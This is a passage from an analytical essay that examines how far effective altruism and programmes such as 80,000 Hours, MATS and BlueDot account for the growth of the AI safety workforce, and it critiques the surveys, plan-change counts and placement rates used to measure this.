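"Over 60%" may still be accurate, since Bergal gave feedback on drafts of the guide and the unrounded figure could be slightly above 60. The bigger problem is that 80,000 Hours uses a survey of what people found important to support a counterfactual claim, that AI safety would not have grown nearly as much without active field-building. The claim could well be true, but this result can't establish it. 80,000 Hours also has an interest in the matter, as the second most common answer in the survey and one of the funder's larger grantees.

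### Five careers behind the percentages

Bergal could not publish the respondents' written answers, so she instead asked nine people how they had come to their work and which influences had been most important or had made the most difference. Most of the published accounts combine a summary written by the AI model Claude with quotations from the person. Bergal picked people who had started relevant work within about the past five years and seemed to be doing it well, and describes the selection as to some extent cherry-picked. Two of the nine work at Coefficient Giving. The nine accounts can't be used to estimate how common any route is, but they are very helpful for seeing what might lie behind a survey answer.

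Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, had long thought that superintelligence would be frightening but assumed that nobody would build it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined a reading group run by the university's AI safety group, made most of his close friends there, and became increasingly convinced that the problem was urgent. He met Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, at one of the group's retreats, and says a conversation they had probably got him his current job. He then did MATS at Redwood and stayed. His account doesn't mention effective altruism, but if he had named his university group in the survey, he would be in the same category as someone who had spent three years running an EA group.

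Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, is harder to classify. Someone gave him a copy of Ord's *The Precipice* when he arrived at Harvard. There was no formal AI safety group yet, but seven to ten people met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. He joined them, went to a long workshop and a Redwood training camp, and later ran the AI safety group that had since formed. He gives much of the credit to students who noticed him early and kept telling him to apply for things. The book was by an EA philosopher, the dining-hall group was about existential risk in general, and the later steps were all about AI. Survey researchers would have to classify his path as EA community building, AI safety field-building, or both.

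Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, ranked seven influences in order of importance:

1. the EA group at his university
2. *The Precipice*
3. Icecone, a 2022 workshop on AI risk in Berkeley
4. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length piece of fan fiction by Yudkowsky
5. an online reading group run by MATS
6. an unsuccessful application to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation
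7. the research phase of MATS

MATS is fifth on Kidd's list, so a question that allowed four answers would have left it out, even though he says its research phase started his career. He may never have applied to MATS without the EA group, which introduced him to AI safety. From his top four answers, we would conclude that his path into the field was almost entirely due to EA and owed very little to AI safety training, whereas his last job before joining the MATS staff would suggest the opposite.

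Marius Hobbhahn was heading towards AI safety work for years before he joined MATS. Someone gave him Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and he later took a master's degree and started a PhD in machine learning to prepare for safety work. In 2022 he got a personal grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which he says removed his worries about money and a stable career. He did MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He says that Apollo would not exist without MATS, and Kidd quotes a similar statement from him in an appeal for donations to MATS. This is strong evidence that Apollo's founding depended on MATS, but much weaker evidence that MATS brought Hobbhahn into the field, since he was already doing safety research. We also can't credit MATS with every job at Apollo, because some of the staff would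 presumably have found safety work elsewhere.

The clearest case of EA changing someone's direction is Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. He found LessWrong and effective altruism at 14 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, went to a summer programme linked to the rationalists, and made friends in the EA group at Cambridge. He was still fairly sure he would go into finance, and thought AI safety "kind of weird and vague". A call with 80,000 Hours convinced him to stop trying to be certain before he started, and put him in touch with people doing the work, some of whom he already knew but hadn't thought to approach. He still nearly took a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street before choosing a year of AI safety internships. He then got a job at Anthropic, had a mentor he describes as fantastic, and found work that suited him so well that his staying in the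 field was "pretty overdetermined".

Nanda's account makes it quite believable that he would be in finance today without effective altruism, but it is much harder to tell which part of effective altruism he needed. The novel, the summer programme, the Cambridge group and the 80,000 Hours call all came before his decision, and each might have had little effect without the others. If each were credited with his career, that career would be counted four times.

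### People the survey could not reach

Readers of the LessWrong post raised several objections, mostly about whether this recruiting had done any good rather than whether the 60% was right. Some of the objections also bear on what a survey of the field can measure.

One reader worried that capacity building feeds people into ordinary AI development, which could bring dangerous systems sooner. A commenter from MATS replied that about eight of its alumni work in safety for each one who works on making AI more capable. Another reader argued that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was, loosely speaking, a result of recruiting people to worry about existential risk. If these companies count, the reader said, the whole effort has probably done more harm than good. Bergal answered that anyone who counts the companies must also credit the same efforts with the broader movement to reduce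 catastrophic risks, and thought the world would be worse off with neither. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, made a similar point but still found it plausible that the net effect had been negative.

The 2023 survey would normally miss people who discovered AI through an EA group and went on to build more powerful models with no interest in safety. It would also normally miss people put off by a clumsy introduction, a harm that Bergal acknowledges in an appendix. Including them would not change the EA share of the safety workforce, but it would change any estimate of how reliably EA groups turn interested students into safety researchers.

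In a further objection, one reader said they had met dozens of people with experience in other worthy fields who seemed to feel pressure to move into AI whatever their skills. Someone involved with Kairos replied that the field needs many kinds of worker besides researchers, and that able people often stay away because they underrate themselves. Another commenter said they knew two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who were now doing exceptional work on AI risk. These arguments are about the value of a career move, which a headcount doesn't measure. Each doctor would count as one successful entrant, with no record of the public health work they gave up.

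Another reader expected that perhaps half of the people starting in AI safety over the following year would never catch up with AI systems at research, and so favoured putting less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment. A commenter answered that very little of what people in AI safety achieve comes through their research. Someone else asked whether the prospect of powerful AI arriving soon is a reason to prefer direct work to capacity building. Bergal thought it counted somewhat against programmes for high-school students, but replied that otherwise people often start doing useful work less than a year after first engaging with the subject, some while still at university. If so, the make-up of the field can change quickly, and influences from 2020 to 2022 may be a poor guide to how people were entering it by 2026.

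### Entry before and after 2023

Bergal thinks the routes into AI safety have changed. In Bergal's view, many more of the people doing valuable AI safety work before 2023 had got involved through effective altruism than directly through AI safety, whereas now it is more common to come across AI safety directly. Bergal gives no figures for this impression, but few people are better placed to judge, since Bergal's team funds most of the large programmes on both routes.

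The survey can't test the claim because nearly everything it measured happened before the supposed change. Comparing it with the 2020 survey doesn't help either. A survey would help if it sampled people independently of the programmes, recorded when each of them entered the field, and distinguished EA groups from AI safety groups.

There are good reasons to expect such a change around that time. Berger describes two upheavals that came close together. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major funder of EA causes, collapsed in late 2022, which made effective altruism less attractive as an introduction to AI safety. Public interest in AI also surged after the release of systems like ChatGPT, so people could hear about the risks from the news.

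The funders and organisers were moving in the same direction. Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team had once been called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". In 2023 a working group of people from Open Philanthropy and leading EA organisations discussed how far to separate the causes. *Update on cause area focus working group* reports that seven of the eight people who answered the group's closing survey agreed that Open Philanthropy should generously fund promising efforts to build an AI safety community. There was also near-consensus against big media campaigns for effective altruism under its own name, at least for the time being. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* later described the supply of people for AI safety as much stronger than the supply for neighbouring causes, thanks to MATS and the other fellowships.

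Meanwhile, EA events were turning towards AI, which blurs the line between the two routes. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes an EA retreat where people responded to a talk on earning money to give it away much as a room of strangers might have. Almost all the other sessions were about technical AI safety or AI policy. The author, who had mostly experienced such retreats before 2023, found this rather shocking. Someone who went to that retreat only to learn about AI safety, and later took a job in the field, could truthfully say in a survey that an EA event was one of their top four influences.

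## Surveys of effective altruists and of alignment researchers

Open Philanthropy chose the people it surveyed. An open survey takes answers from anyone who sees the link and decides to respond, so no funder chooses the sample, but the respondents in effect select themselves. Two open surveys include people in the AI safety workforce. The EA Survey covers effective altruists, some of whom work on AI, and a 2024 survey by the company AE Studio covers alignment researchers, including some effective altruists.

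### Who answers the EA Survey

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, runs the EA Survey, whose newest results are from 2024. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* invited anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or had any engagement with the community. The survey drew 2,078 people, far fewer than in 2022. The number who gave their gender fell from 3,245 in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024. About 29% of the 2024 respondents came to the survey through a direct email, 18.5% through 80,000 Hours and 15% through the blog Astral Codex Ten.

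There is no list of all effective altruists, so nobody can draw a random sample of them or check whether a sample is representative. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges this and gives rough response rates for earlier editions of the survey. About 39% of the staff in one Oxford office of EA organisations answered, as did 43% of local group members, but only 19% of the members of Giving What We Can, who have pledged part of their income to charity. People more involved in the movement seem more likely to respond. The makeup of the sample also depends on how people reach the survey. In 2020, 59% of those who came through a link someone had shared were men, compared with 83% of those who had signed up for emails in an earlier edition.

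### How they found the movement

In 2024 the largest group of respondents (17.9%) had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew. Another 15.8% had heard of it from 80,000 Hours, 12.7% from a book, article or blog post, and about 8% from a local or university EA group. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* and *EA Survey 2022* had the same two sources at the top:

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
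|---|---|---|---|
| First heard of EA from a personal contact | 16.3% | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| First heard of EA from 80,000 Hours | 12.8% | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| Said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved | 50.7% | 58.0% | 59.2% |

The last row comes from a separate question that asked what had helped people get involved and allowed multiple answers. In 2024, 45% chose personal contact with effective altruists, 34% chose the charity evaluator GiveWell, and 31% chose an EA group.

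80,000 Hours promotes the survey, which somewhat inflates 80,000 Hours' results. When Rethink Priorities excluded everyone who had come to the 2024 survey from 80,000 Hours, the share who first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%, and the share who called 80,000 Hours important fell from 59% to 53%. Respondents still called it important more often than any other source.

Rethink Priorities also read 1,196 written answers to see whether outreach had played a part in people's first contact with effective altruism. Active outreach, such as an advertisement or a student group, played a part in 31% of cases. Passive outreach played a part in another 24%, for example when someone searched for ethical careers and found a website that effective altruists had made. The other 45% involved neither, and included people who heard about effective altruism from a friend or read about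 it in the news.

EA community building can also influence people after that first contact. Among highly engaged respondents, 40% said an EA group had been important in getting them involved, compared with 19% of the less engaged. For EA Global conferences, the figures were 25% of the highly engaged and 3% of the less engaged. Some of this difference is circular, because the survey lists attending an EA Global conference as an example of considerable engagement.

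All these figures describe effective altruists in general, including people whose main concern is malaria or factory farming. Those who went on to work in AI safety may well have had different introductions.

### How many of them work on AI

About 70% of respondents in 2024 thought AI risks should be a top or near-top priority for resources. Far fewer could have been working on them, since only 29% said their main way of doing good was full-time work on any impactful cause.

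The latest usable figure for how many effective altruists work on AI comes from the 2019 survey, which asked people which problems they were working on. *EA Survey 2020* dropped the question. *How are resources in EA allocated across issues* uses the 2019 answers from people who rated their engagement at the highest of five levels, and puts AI's share at 18%, the largest of any cause.

The 18% is AI's share of all the causes ticked, not the share of respondents who do some work on AI. Respondents could tick several causes, and the author scaled the answers to add up to about 100%. If 100 people tick 150 causes between them, and 27 of them tick AI, then AI gets 18% of the ticks even though 27% of the people do some work on it.

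The author applied the 18% to an estimated 2,360 people and arrived at about 430 effective altruists working on AI. In October 2021 the author added a correction saying that the figure of about 2,300 covered the top two levels of engagement, so it was too high for the top level alone. The estimate of 430 may still be right, because the author had also found a very similar spread of causes at the second-highest level, but it covers a broader group than the original calculation assumed.

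The 2019 figure of 430 also calls for caution because Hilton put the whole field at about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022. Dividing 430 by 400 would mean that effective altruists made up 108% of the field. Presumably many of the people who ticked AI in 2019 worked on it part-time or had supporting jobs that Hilton left out. One reader of the 2019 estimate suggested halving its figure for people building the EA movement, because many of them were volunteers who organised groups in their spare time. The AI figure may need a similar cut, but nobody has worked out how large.

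### Why the percentage can't be turned around

Even a perfect figure for how many effective altruists work in AI safety would not tell us how many AI safety workers are effective altruists. The first is a share of the movement and the second is a share of the field. To get from one to the other we need the size of both:

share of the field who are effective altruists = (number of effective altruists × share of them in AI safety) ÷ number of people in AI safety

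Some invented numbers show how much this matters:

| Effective altruists | Share of them in AI safety | People in AI safety | Share of the field who are effective altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 600 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 5,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 5,000 | 20% |

In each of the first three rows, exactly 500 effective altruists work in AI safety, but they range from most of the field to a small part of it. From the first row to the last, the percentage of effective altruists who work in AI safety doubles, while the percentage of the field who are effective altruists falls from 83% to 20%. Someone who followed only the EA Survey could easily conclude that effective altruists were becoming a larger part of the field when they were becoming a smaller one.

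The available inputs are too imprecise for this calculation. Rethink Priorities cites estimates of between about 4,700 and 13,000 active effective altruists. If 6% of them worked in AI safety, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would make up between 26% and 71% of the field, based on McAleese's 2025 count of 1,100 people. That range comes entirely from uncertainty about the number of effective altruists.

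The share of effective altruists who work in AI safety is also uncertain, because the people who answer the EA Survey are probably not typical. For example, if 500 of 10,000 effective altruists worked in AI safety, and 40% of those 500 answered the survey but only 15% of the other 9,500 did, there would be 200 answers from AI safety workers and 1,425 from other people. The share in the survey would be about 12%, when the true share is 5%. Multiplying 12% by 10,000 would then give an estimate of about 1,200 effective altruists in AI safety instead of 500.

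Both problems would disappear if someone took a fair sample of AI safety workers and asked them directly about effective altruism.

### AE Studio's alignment researchers

AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists in early 2024, using a separate form for each group. It found nearly all its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum. *Survey for alignment researchers* offered to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation of the respondent's choice for completing an anonymous form. AE Studio expected this to take 10 to 15 minutes, though one researcher took 30. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports the results from 124 respondents in the alignment sample and about 250 in the EA sample.

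The forms covered personality, moral values, politics and opinions on research. The published results do not give how many alignment researchers considered themselves effective altruists, or how many had first heard of AI safety through EA. AE Studio has released the anonymised answers with the code for its *Alignment survey dashboard*, so anyone can analyse them further. No later survey seems to have put either question to a broad sample of the field.

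The design also separated the two groups whose overlap we want to know. AE Studio meant the EA form for people who were not involved in technical alignment, so effective altruists who did alignment research belonged in the other sample, and the published results don't identify them there. When a reader asked about the overlap, AE Studio pointed out that the two samples had given very different answers about how involved they were in alignment, and took this as strong evidence that they were different people. That eases the concern that the same people filled in both forms, but it doesn't show how the alignment researchers got into the field.

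The alignment researchers surveyed were mostly under 30, with almost nine men for every woman, while the effective altruists surveyed were mostly over 30, with about two men for every woman. Most of the researchers could still have come from EA, if the effective altruists who move into alignment research are mostly young men with computer science degrees.

### Was the sample typical?

Readers disagreed about whom AE Studio's survey had reached. One, who had started the form, found it long and given up, doubted that busy researchers would finish a survey from a little-known company. This reader expected the respondents to be mostly junior people, often without full-time jobs in the field, and expected the "organisation leaders" among them to be running small, informal projects.

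AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. It also listed the employers respondents had named, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

The funding figure is good evidence against the suggestion that these were mostly hobbyists. The list of employers is weaker evidence, since a single respondent could put an organisation on it. Respondents also didn't have to name their employer, which may explain why Google DeepMind is missing even though McAleese credits it with 30 safety researchers. About 22 of the 124 researchers (18%) said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. That is a high proportion, and it fits the critic's guess that many of the organisations were small.

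Another respondent said that people had shared the link in the Slack workspace of AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme for newcomers. The camp was short of money at the time, and this person had filled in the form largely to send it the $40, and was unsure whether they counted as an alignment researcher. AE Studio made 93 donations on behalf of alignment researchers, 37 of them (40%) to AI Safety Camp. AE Studio thought the camp's public appeal for funds might explain this, and noted that only seven of the 124 said they were involved with the camp. That may be right, but former participants and friends of the camp could also have answered without counting themselves as involved.

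The results depend on who answered. The same respondent used AE Studio's online tool to compare people who had published a paper on alignment with people who hadn't. About 55% of those who had published supported pausing or greatly slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. Ties to effective altruism could differ as much between experienced researchers and newcomers.

The choice of forums is probably a bigger problem for measuring EA's share than AI Safety Camp. A researcher in a university department who reads neither LessWrong nor the EA Forum was unlikely to see the link. So even if AE Studio had published an EA share for its sample, it would probably have been too high for the field. McAleese counted 300 technical workers in 2022 and 600 in 2025, so the 124 respondents would still be about a fifth to two fifths of the technical field if all of them belonged to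 it. With better recruitment, a survey of this size could do much to establish EA's share.

AE Studio also reported that effective altruists found AI risk less promising than global health or animal welfare. Rethink Priorities objected that in its own data, both the more than 500 people working at EA organisations and the more than 800 doing direct work ranked AI risk and biosecurity highest. AE Studio answered that it had asked a different question, since a person can call every cause "promising" but can't give them all the most money, and it accepted that Rethink Priorities' results were the better guide to priorities. Another likely reason for the difference is that AE Studio had steered effective altruists who worked on technical alignment towards its separate survey of alignment researchers, and removing the people most committed to AI safety would lower the group's average enthusiasm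 for it.

### Calling oneself an effective altruist

Suppose a good survey found that 400 of 1,000 AI safety workers call themselves effective altruists. That 40% would be the share who identify with EA now, which can differ from the share who entered the field through it. If 100 of the 400 adopted the label only after they started work, and another 200 people came in through an EA student group but no longer use the label, then 500 of the 1,000 (50%) came through EA. If instead 200 adopted the label late and 100 dropped it, the share who came through EA is 30%.

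The EA Survey is especially likely to miss people who have dropped the label, because they have little reason to fill it in. Rethink Priorities can follow respondents from one edition to the next if they log in or give the same email address. It found no matching 2024 response for roughly three quarters of the people it tried to follow from 2022. Some may have left the movement, perhaps after the collapse of FTX, while others may have ignored the survey or used a new address, and the data can't distinguish between these cases.

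Some people never call themselves effective altruists. A reader of an earlier edition compared being asked whether they identify as one to being asked whether they are a good person, and would not say yes however much they gave or did. A researcher who felt the same way could have spent years in an EA group and still answer no.

People may also start calling themselves effective altruists after they enter the field. Someone who joins an AI safety organisation from a machine learning PhD may find that many colleagues are effective altruists, and start going to their conferences. Outsiders may even apply the label for them. In the comments on *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, 80,000 Hours' guide to the problem, one person argued that because AI safety was once so neglected, effective altruists probably started most of its organisations, which people therefore see as EA organisations.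 By that reasoning, even employees who had never heard of EA before they applied would work for an EA organisation.

Some evidence suggests that people often move in the other direction, joining effective altruism first and taking up AI safety later. Past Rethink Priorities surveys found that about 60% of longtermists previously favoured a different cause. That fits the familiar story of a student who joins an EA group because of malaria nets and is later persuaded to worry about AI. However, the figure measures which causes people prioritise, and many of these longtermists will never have worked on AI. It also doesn't show whether they held their earlier view before or after they found effective altruism.

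Dates would be more useful than labels. The EA Survey already records the year each respondent got involved in effective altruism. If it also recorded the year of their first job in AI safety, Rethink Priorities could at least identify those who got involved in EA after they had started working in AI safety.

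## What 80,000 Hours and training programmes record about their alumni

Organisations that advise or train people can establish the timing of someone's career more easily than a one-off survey can, because they know when that person had a call or finished a course and can ask a few years later where they work. 80,000 Hours has kept such records for more than a decade, though it now trusts any single total much less than it once did.

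### What counts as a plan change

80,000 Hours counts "plan changes". In its glossary, it defined a significant plan change as a case where someone told the organisation they had shifted their career plans because of 80,000 Hours, and expected to have more impact as a result.

Many early plan changes were about donating money. Of the 107 people in 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014), 39 were earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate more. They expected to give over £2.5 million in the next three years, and credited 80,000 Hours with £700,000 of it.

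80,000 Hours was by 2018 rating each plan change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, according to how much extra good it expected its own influence to produce. The rating depended on how likely the person was to have made the same move anyway, and on how much better the new path was than the old one. For example, if a new job would do 200 units more good than the old plan, and there was an even chance that the person would have taken it anyway, the change would be worth 0.5 × 200 = 100 units. 80,000 Hours also deducted some of the value if the person would probably have reached an equally good job later. These adjustments could take off 20% or less, or 80% or more, so 80,000 Hours could take at least four times as much credit for one person as for another in an identical job.

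Adding up the ratings gave a total score. By the end of 2018 it looked like this, before small deductions for downgraded cases and for five changes that 80,000 Hours judged harmful:

| Rating | People | Share of people | Points | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,986 | 93% | 1,986 | 31% |
| 10 | 133 | 6% | 1,330 | 21% |
| 100 | 20 | 1% | 2,000 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 1 | Under 0.1% | 1,000 | 16% |

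Twenty-one people accounted for almost half the points, and one of them for 16%. 80,000 Hours thought its best cases were worth more than 100 times its smallest ones, so the ratings should span an even wider range. All the changes rated 100, and most of those rated 10, concerned global catastrophic risks or "meta" work such as building effective altruism. The published totals don't separate out AI.

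Two of the published cases involved AI policy. Cullen, a Harvard law student already interested in effective altruism, had been choosing between corporate law, to earn money to donate, and legal work on prisons or the environment. In 2017 an 80,000 Hours adviser suggested AI policy and made some introductions. The Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford then took Cullen on as an intern and later offered a job. Cullen and 80,000 Hours both thought this would have been quite unlikely otherwise. Michael Page had heard of effective altruism through press coverage of earning to give, and left a legal career after reading an 80,000 Hours article. Page later advised OpenAI on AI policy, and estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought the move into direct work forward by two years. The scoring system gave points on the same scale for Cullen's change of direction and Page's earlier move.

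### Why 80,000 Hours revised the measure

80,000 Hours learned in 2019 that it had overstated its effect on people's career plans. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at its funder Open Philanthropy, had contacted some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review and asked them in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some described a much smaller role for it than the review had. Cotra estimated that the review had made 80,000 Hours' effect on the plan changes it tracked look twice as large as it was. After checking its own cases, 80,000 Hours found that five changes it had rated 100 or more did not meet the new standard. In *Our mistakes*, it ranks the overstatement as the most important mistake it found that year.

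80,000 Hours had overestimated its effect most for people who already had ties to effective altruism, because the EA community often helps people change careers without any help from 80,000 Hours. Halving the estimate of 80,000 Hours' effect therefore doesn't mean halving the estimate for EA community building as a whole. If an EA student group would have steered someone into AI safety anyway, 80,000 Hours should take less credit for that person, but the credit due to EA community building stays the same.

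The evaluation also didn't account for the skills and connections that people would have gained by staying longer in their old jobs if 80,000 Hours hadn't sped up their moves. Its estimates of what people gave up by changing course were muddled too, in a way that probably made the organisation look more cost-effective.

80,000 Hours replaced the old score with two systems. One counts "criteria-based" plan changes, which staff can identify quickly from survey answers. A change qualifies if the person took a different job or graduate course and there is at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. The other covers a small number of "top" plan changes, which staff study in depth. They ask about other influences and no longer take people's claims that 80,000 Hours changed their direction at face value.

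Todd (2021), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, reported 188 criteria-based plan changes and a net 11 new top plan changes for 2020. Todd, then chief executive, also thought that 80,000 Hours had produced fewer plan changes in 2018 and 2019 than in 2017, despite a bigger budget. The leading explanation was that its audience had grown very fast between 2015 and 2017, and the people easiest to persuade had changed careers soon after finding it. If so, the number of career changes per new reader in those years is a poor guide to what further outreach would achieve.

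80,000 Hours uses the in-depth studies to calculate a score it calls the DIPY. Brenton Mayer, who ran the organisation's impact evaluation until late 2022, listed the score's defects in the discussion of 80,000 Hours' review of 2021 and 2022. The score lags events by years and takes hundreds of hours to produce. Raters often disagree with each other about the same case, and with their own earlier ratings. Most of the evidence comes from conversations with 80,000 Hours' own staff, and people may tell staff what they want to hear. The cases are confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

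Mayer therefore preferred to weigh several sources together, including the EA Survey and Open Philanthropy's surveys, in which respondents named 80,000 Hours more often than almost anything else. That is a sensible way to run an organisation, but it means that 80,000 Hours' view of its own effect isn't independent of those surveys, so agreement between them isn't extra confirmation.

### From 1,021 answers to 19 strong cases

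In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, but staff found that only 266 of them (26%) met the criteria for a plan change. When staff read the answers, they judged 69 cases moderately impressive and 19 the most impressive.

Even the figure of 266 probably overstates how many people changed careers because of 80,000 Hours. If each of them had a 30% chance of not moving without it, we would expect it to have caused about 80 of the moves. If each had a 100% chance, it would have caused all 266. The estimate depends on where people fell between 30% and 100%, and on how accurately they could judge what they would have done otherwise. The survey covered all causes, so only some of these people went into AI safety.

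The 266 also don't show how often 80,000 Hours changes a reader's career. 80,000 Hours advertised the survey in its newsletter and podcast, on its website and social media, and in EA groups online. It also wrote to people who had already reported plan changes, and to people whose new jobs staff had celebrated in an internal "wins" channel. Team leaders sent personal messages to people their programmes had helped. This is a good way to collect successes but not to estimate how common they are, because people the advice hadn't influenced were much less likely to get a personal request.

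The form also recorded 2011 as the year of first contact for anyone who skipped that question, and a coding error hid 14 key questions from a sizeable part of the audience until 80,000 Hours sent a follow-up email.

In the survey, 61% of respondents had already heard of effective altruism when they came across 80,000 Hours, and 59% said the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced their careers. So 80,000 Hours was mostly advising people whom other parts of the movement, or the press, had already reached. Both percentages are probably higher than they would be among all 80,000 Hours readers, because it recruited some respondents through EA channels.

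### The latest totals

80,000 Hours had tracked 604 plan changes by the end of 2022. It guessed that the true number was nearer 2,000, since it hears about only some of them, and that people typically change plans one to four years after the year in which they mainly used its services. Its donation page still gave the figure of 604 in mid-2026. The figure comes without a breakdown by cause, so we can't derive a number of AI safety workers from it.

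More recent figures count placements. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported what it knew about the period from 2023 to mid-2025, after it had begun to concentrate on AI:

| Service | What 80,000 Hours counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Job board, 2024 | People who found an opportunity there and got it | 142 |
| Job board, 2025 so far | The same | 40 |
| Headhunting since 2023 | Placements on which its search had some effect | 24, from 491 searches |

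The headhunting figure is the most relevant to AI safety, because the service supplies lists of candidates mainly to organisations working on AI safety and governance. It also comes closest to a counterfactual measure. In 15 of the cases, an organisation hired someone it had not been considering and who had not applied by another route. But this measures matches between people and employers, so it would include a researcher who was headhunted from one AI safety organisation to another, which would not enlarge the workforce.

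The job board figures cover several causes and include volunteer projects and grants. 80,000 Hours thinks they may understate the true number by a factor of up to three. It later surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 new placements, according to its *Half-year update* (2026). At the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, job board applicants made up about 21% of the top candidates. That is a large share for one website, but applicants often see the same vacancy in several places, and a strong candidate for an AI safety job would probably have checked employers' own pages too.

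80,000 Hours counts fellowships as job board placements, including MATS, which it says it is particularly excited about. If someone finds MATS on the job board and gets a place, 80,000 Hours can count them as a placement, and MATS can count them again when they find a job.

### What a high placement rate means

MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded AI safety organisations. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites these figures and another estimate, also around 80%, that combines alumni data from several technical and governance programmes. The person who made that estimate warned that it might not be very reliable. Zurek doubts that the rate across all advanced fellowships is much above 80% and sees several reasons why it could be lower, especially for short or remote programmes.

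A rate like this depends on how many alumni a programme traces. If a programme has 400 alumni, and 160 of the 200 who answer its survey (80%) work in AI safety, the share among all 400 could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the others do, to 90%, if all of them do. People who have left the field have less reason to answer, so the true share would probably be below 80%. A programme can narrow the range by looking up the people who didn't answer, for example on LinkedIn.

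Nearly 1,000 people from BlueDot's courses now work full-time in AI safety, about 14% of the more than 7,000 it has reached. That share is about a sixth of MATS's, but BlueDot's courses are an early step for people still finding out about the subject, while MATS takes people who have already decided to try research and were chosen from many applicants. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* shows how early that step can be. It reports an old survey about the AGI Safety Fundamentals course in which nearly all of the 61 respondents said they would next look for a job, internship or fellowship. The survey didn't follow up on whether they did.

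A programme can have a high placement rate but a small effect. Zurek points out that a fellowship which admits people less committed to AI safety may see more of them leave, but has more chance to change what they do. In an invented example, two programmes have 100 fellows each. The first admits 75 people who would have entered the field anyway, and 80 of its fellows enter it. The second admits 10 such people, and 40 of its fellows enter the field. The first programme's placement rate is twice as high, but it has added five people to the field and the second has added 30.

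### Recruitment and conversion

Two different things have to happen before someone works in AI safety. Something must make them want to, which is recruitment, and something must turn that wish into a job, which is conversion. Student groups, books and videos mostly recruit. Research fellowships mostly convert, since few people apply for three months of alignment research without already caring about the subject. (A well-known fellowship can recruit a little, by making the field look like a serious career.)

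Zurek finds that many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Suppose one of them gets 5,000 applications for 150 places, and 1,000 of the applicants came through effective altruism (EA) groups. If 60 of those applicants and 90 of the others get in, EA groups supplied 20% of the applicants and 40% of the fellows. If 80% of the fellows then find AI safety jobs, the programme can report 120 successes without mentioning EA groups.

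Without the EA groups, the programme would still have 4,000 applicants for 150 places, and it might still fill every one. Its report would look much the same. The field would lose the difference between what the 60 people from EA groups would have contributed and what their 60 replacements contribute.

The size of that difference depends on how good the applicants who narrowly missed out were, and the evidence is mixed. Zurek argues that selection is noisy. Reviewers at the most popular fellowships have very little time for each of several thousand applications, even good methods of assessment predict performance only moderately well, and similar programmes such as Astra and MATS may look for different things. This suggests that many rejected applicants were about as good as those who got in. But Zurek also reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. If programmes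 would rather leave places empty than lower their standards, taking away the 60 could mean smaller classes. 80,000 Hours likewise says that the gap between the best and second-best candidates for an AI safety job is often significant, particularly in senior roles.

80,000 Hours' advising has become more selective too. It held 31 calls for every 100 applications in 2020 and 14 in 2024, as applications rose from 909 to 9,444. People who get a call have usually already found the website or podcast, or been referred by a friend, so advisers are often helping people act on an interest they already had.

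A placement rate doesn't measure effective altruism's role in a fellowship, since a class made up entirely of former EA organisers and a class with none could both reach 80%. To measure that role, we would need to know how each fellow first heard of AI safety and whether they had belonged to an EA or AI safety group before they applied.

In early 2021, AI Safety Support, which helped newcomers to the field, surveyed people interested in AI safety. Someone who had worked on the survey guessed, from the timing of the answers, that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. If so, those respondents found the subject without an EA group, though many of them may never have taken a job in the field.

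### One career in several reports

Ines is an invented student who joins her university's EA group in 2021 and first hears about AI safety there. In 2022 she takes a BlueDot course. In 2023 she has a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser, who suggests research fellowships, and she finds MATS on the 80,000 Hours job board. She does MATS in 2024 and starts work at an AI safety lab in 2025.

| Record | Does Ines appear in it? |
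|---|---|
| Her EA group's list of successes | Only if a later organiser keeps track of former members |
| BlueDot's alumni in full-time AI safety jobs | Yes |
| 80,000 Hours' plan changes | Only if she reports the change, and there was at least a 30% chance that she wouldn't have made it without 80,000 Hours |
| 80,000 Hours' job board placements | Yes, if 80,000 Hours learns of her place at MATS |
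| MATS alumni working on AI safety | Yes |
| A headcount of the field | Yes, once |

Three organisations could accurately report a total of four successes when the field has gained only one worker. The EA group that recruited her is the least likely to have a record, because its organisers graduate and move away.

If Ines had discovered AI safety through a video instead of the EA group and then taken the same steps, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and MATS would have recorded the same totals. So we can't work out effective altruism's share from those totals, even if they are accurate.

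### More fellows, and employers who want experience

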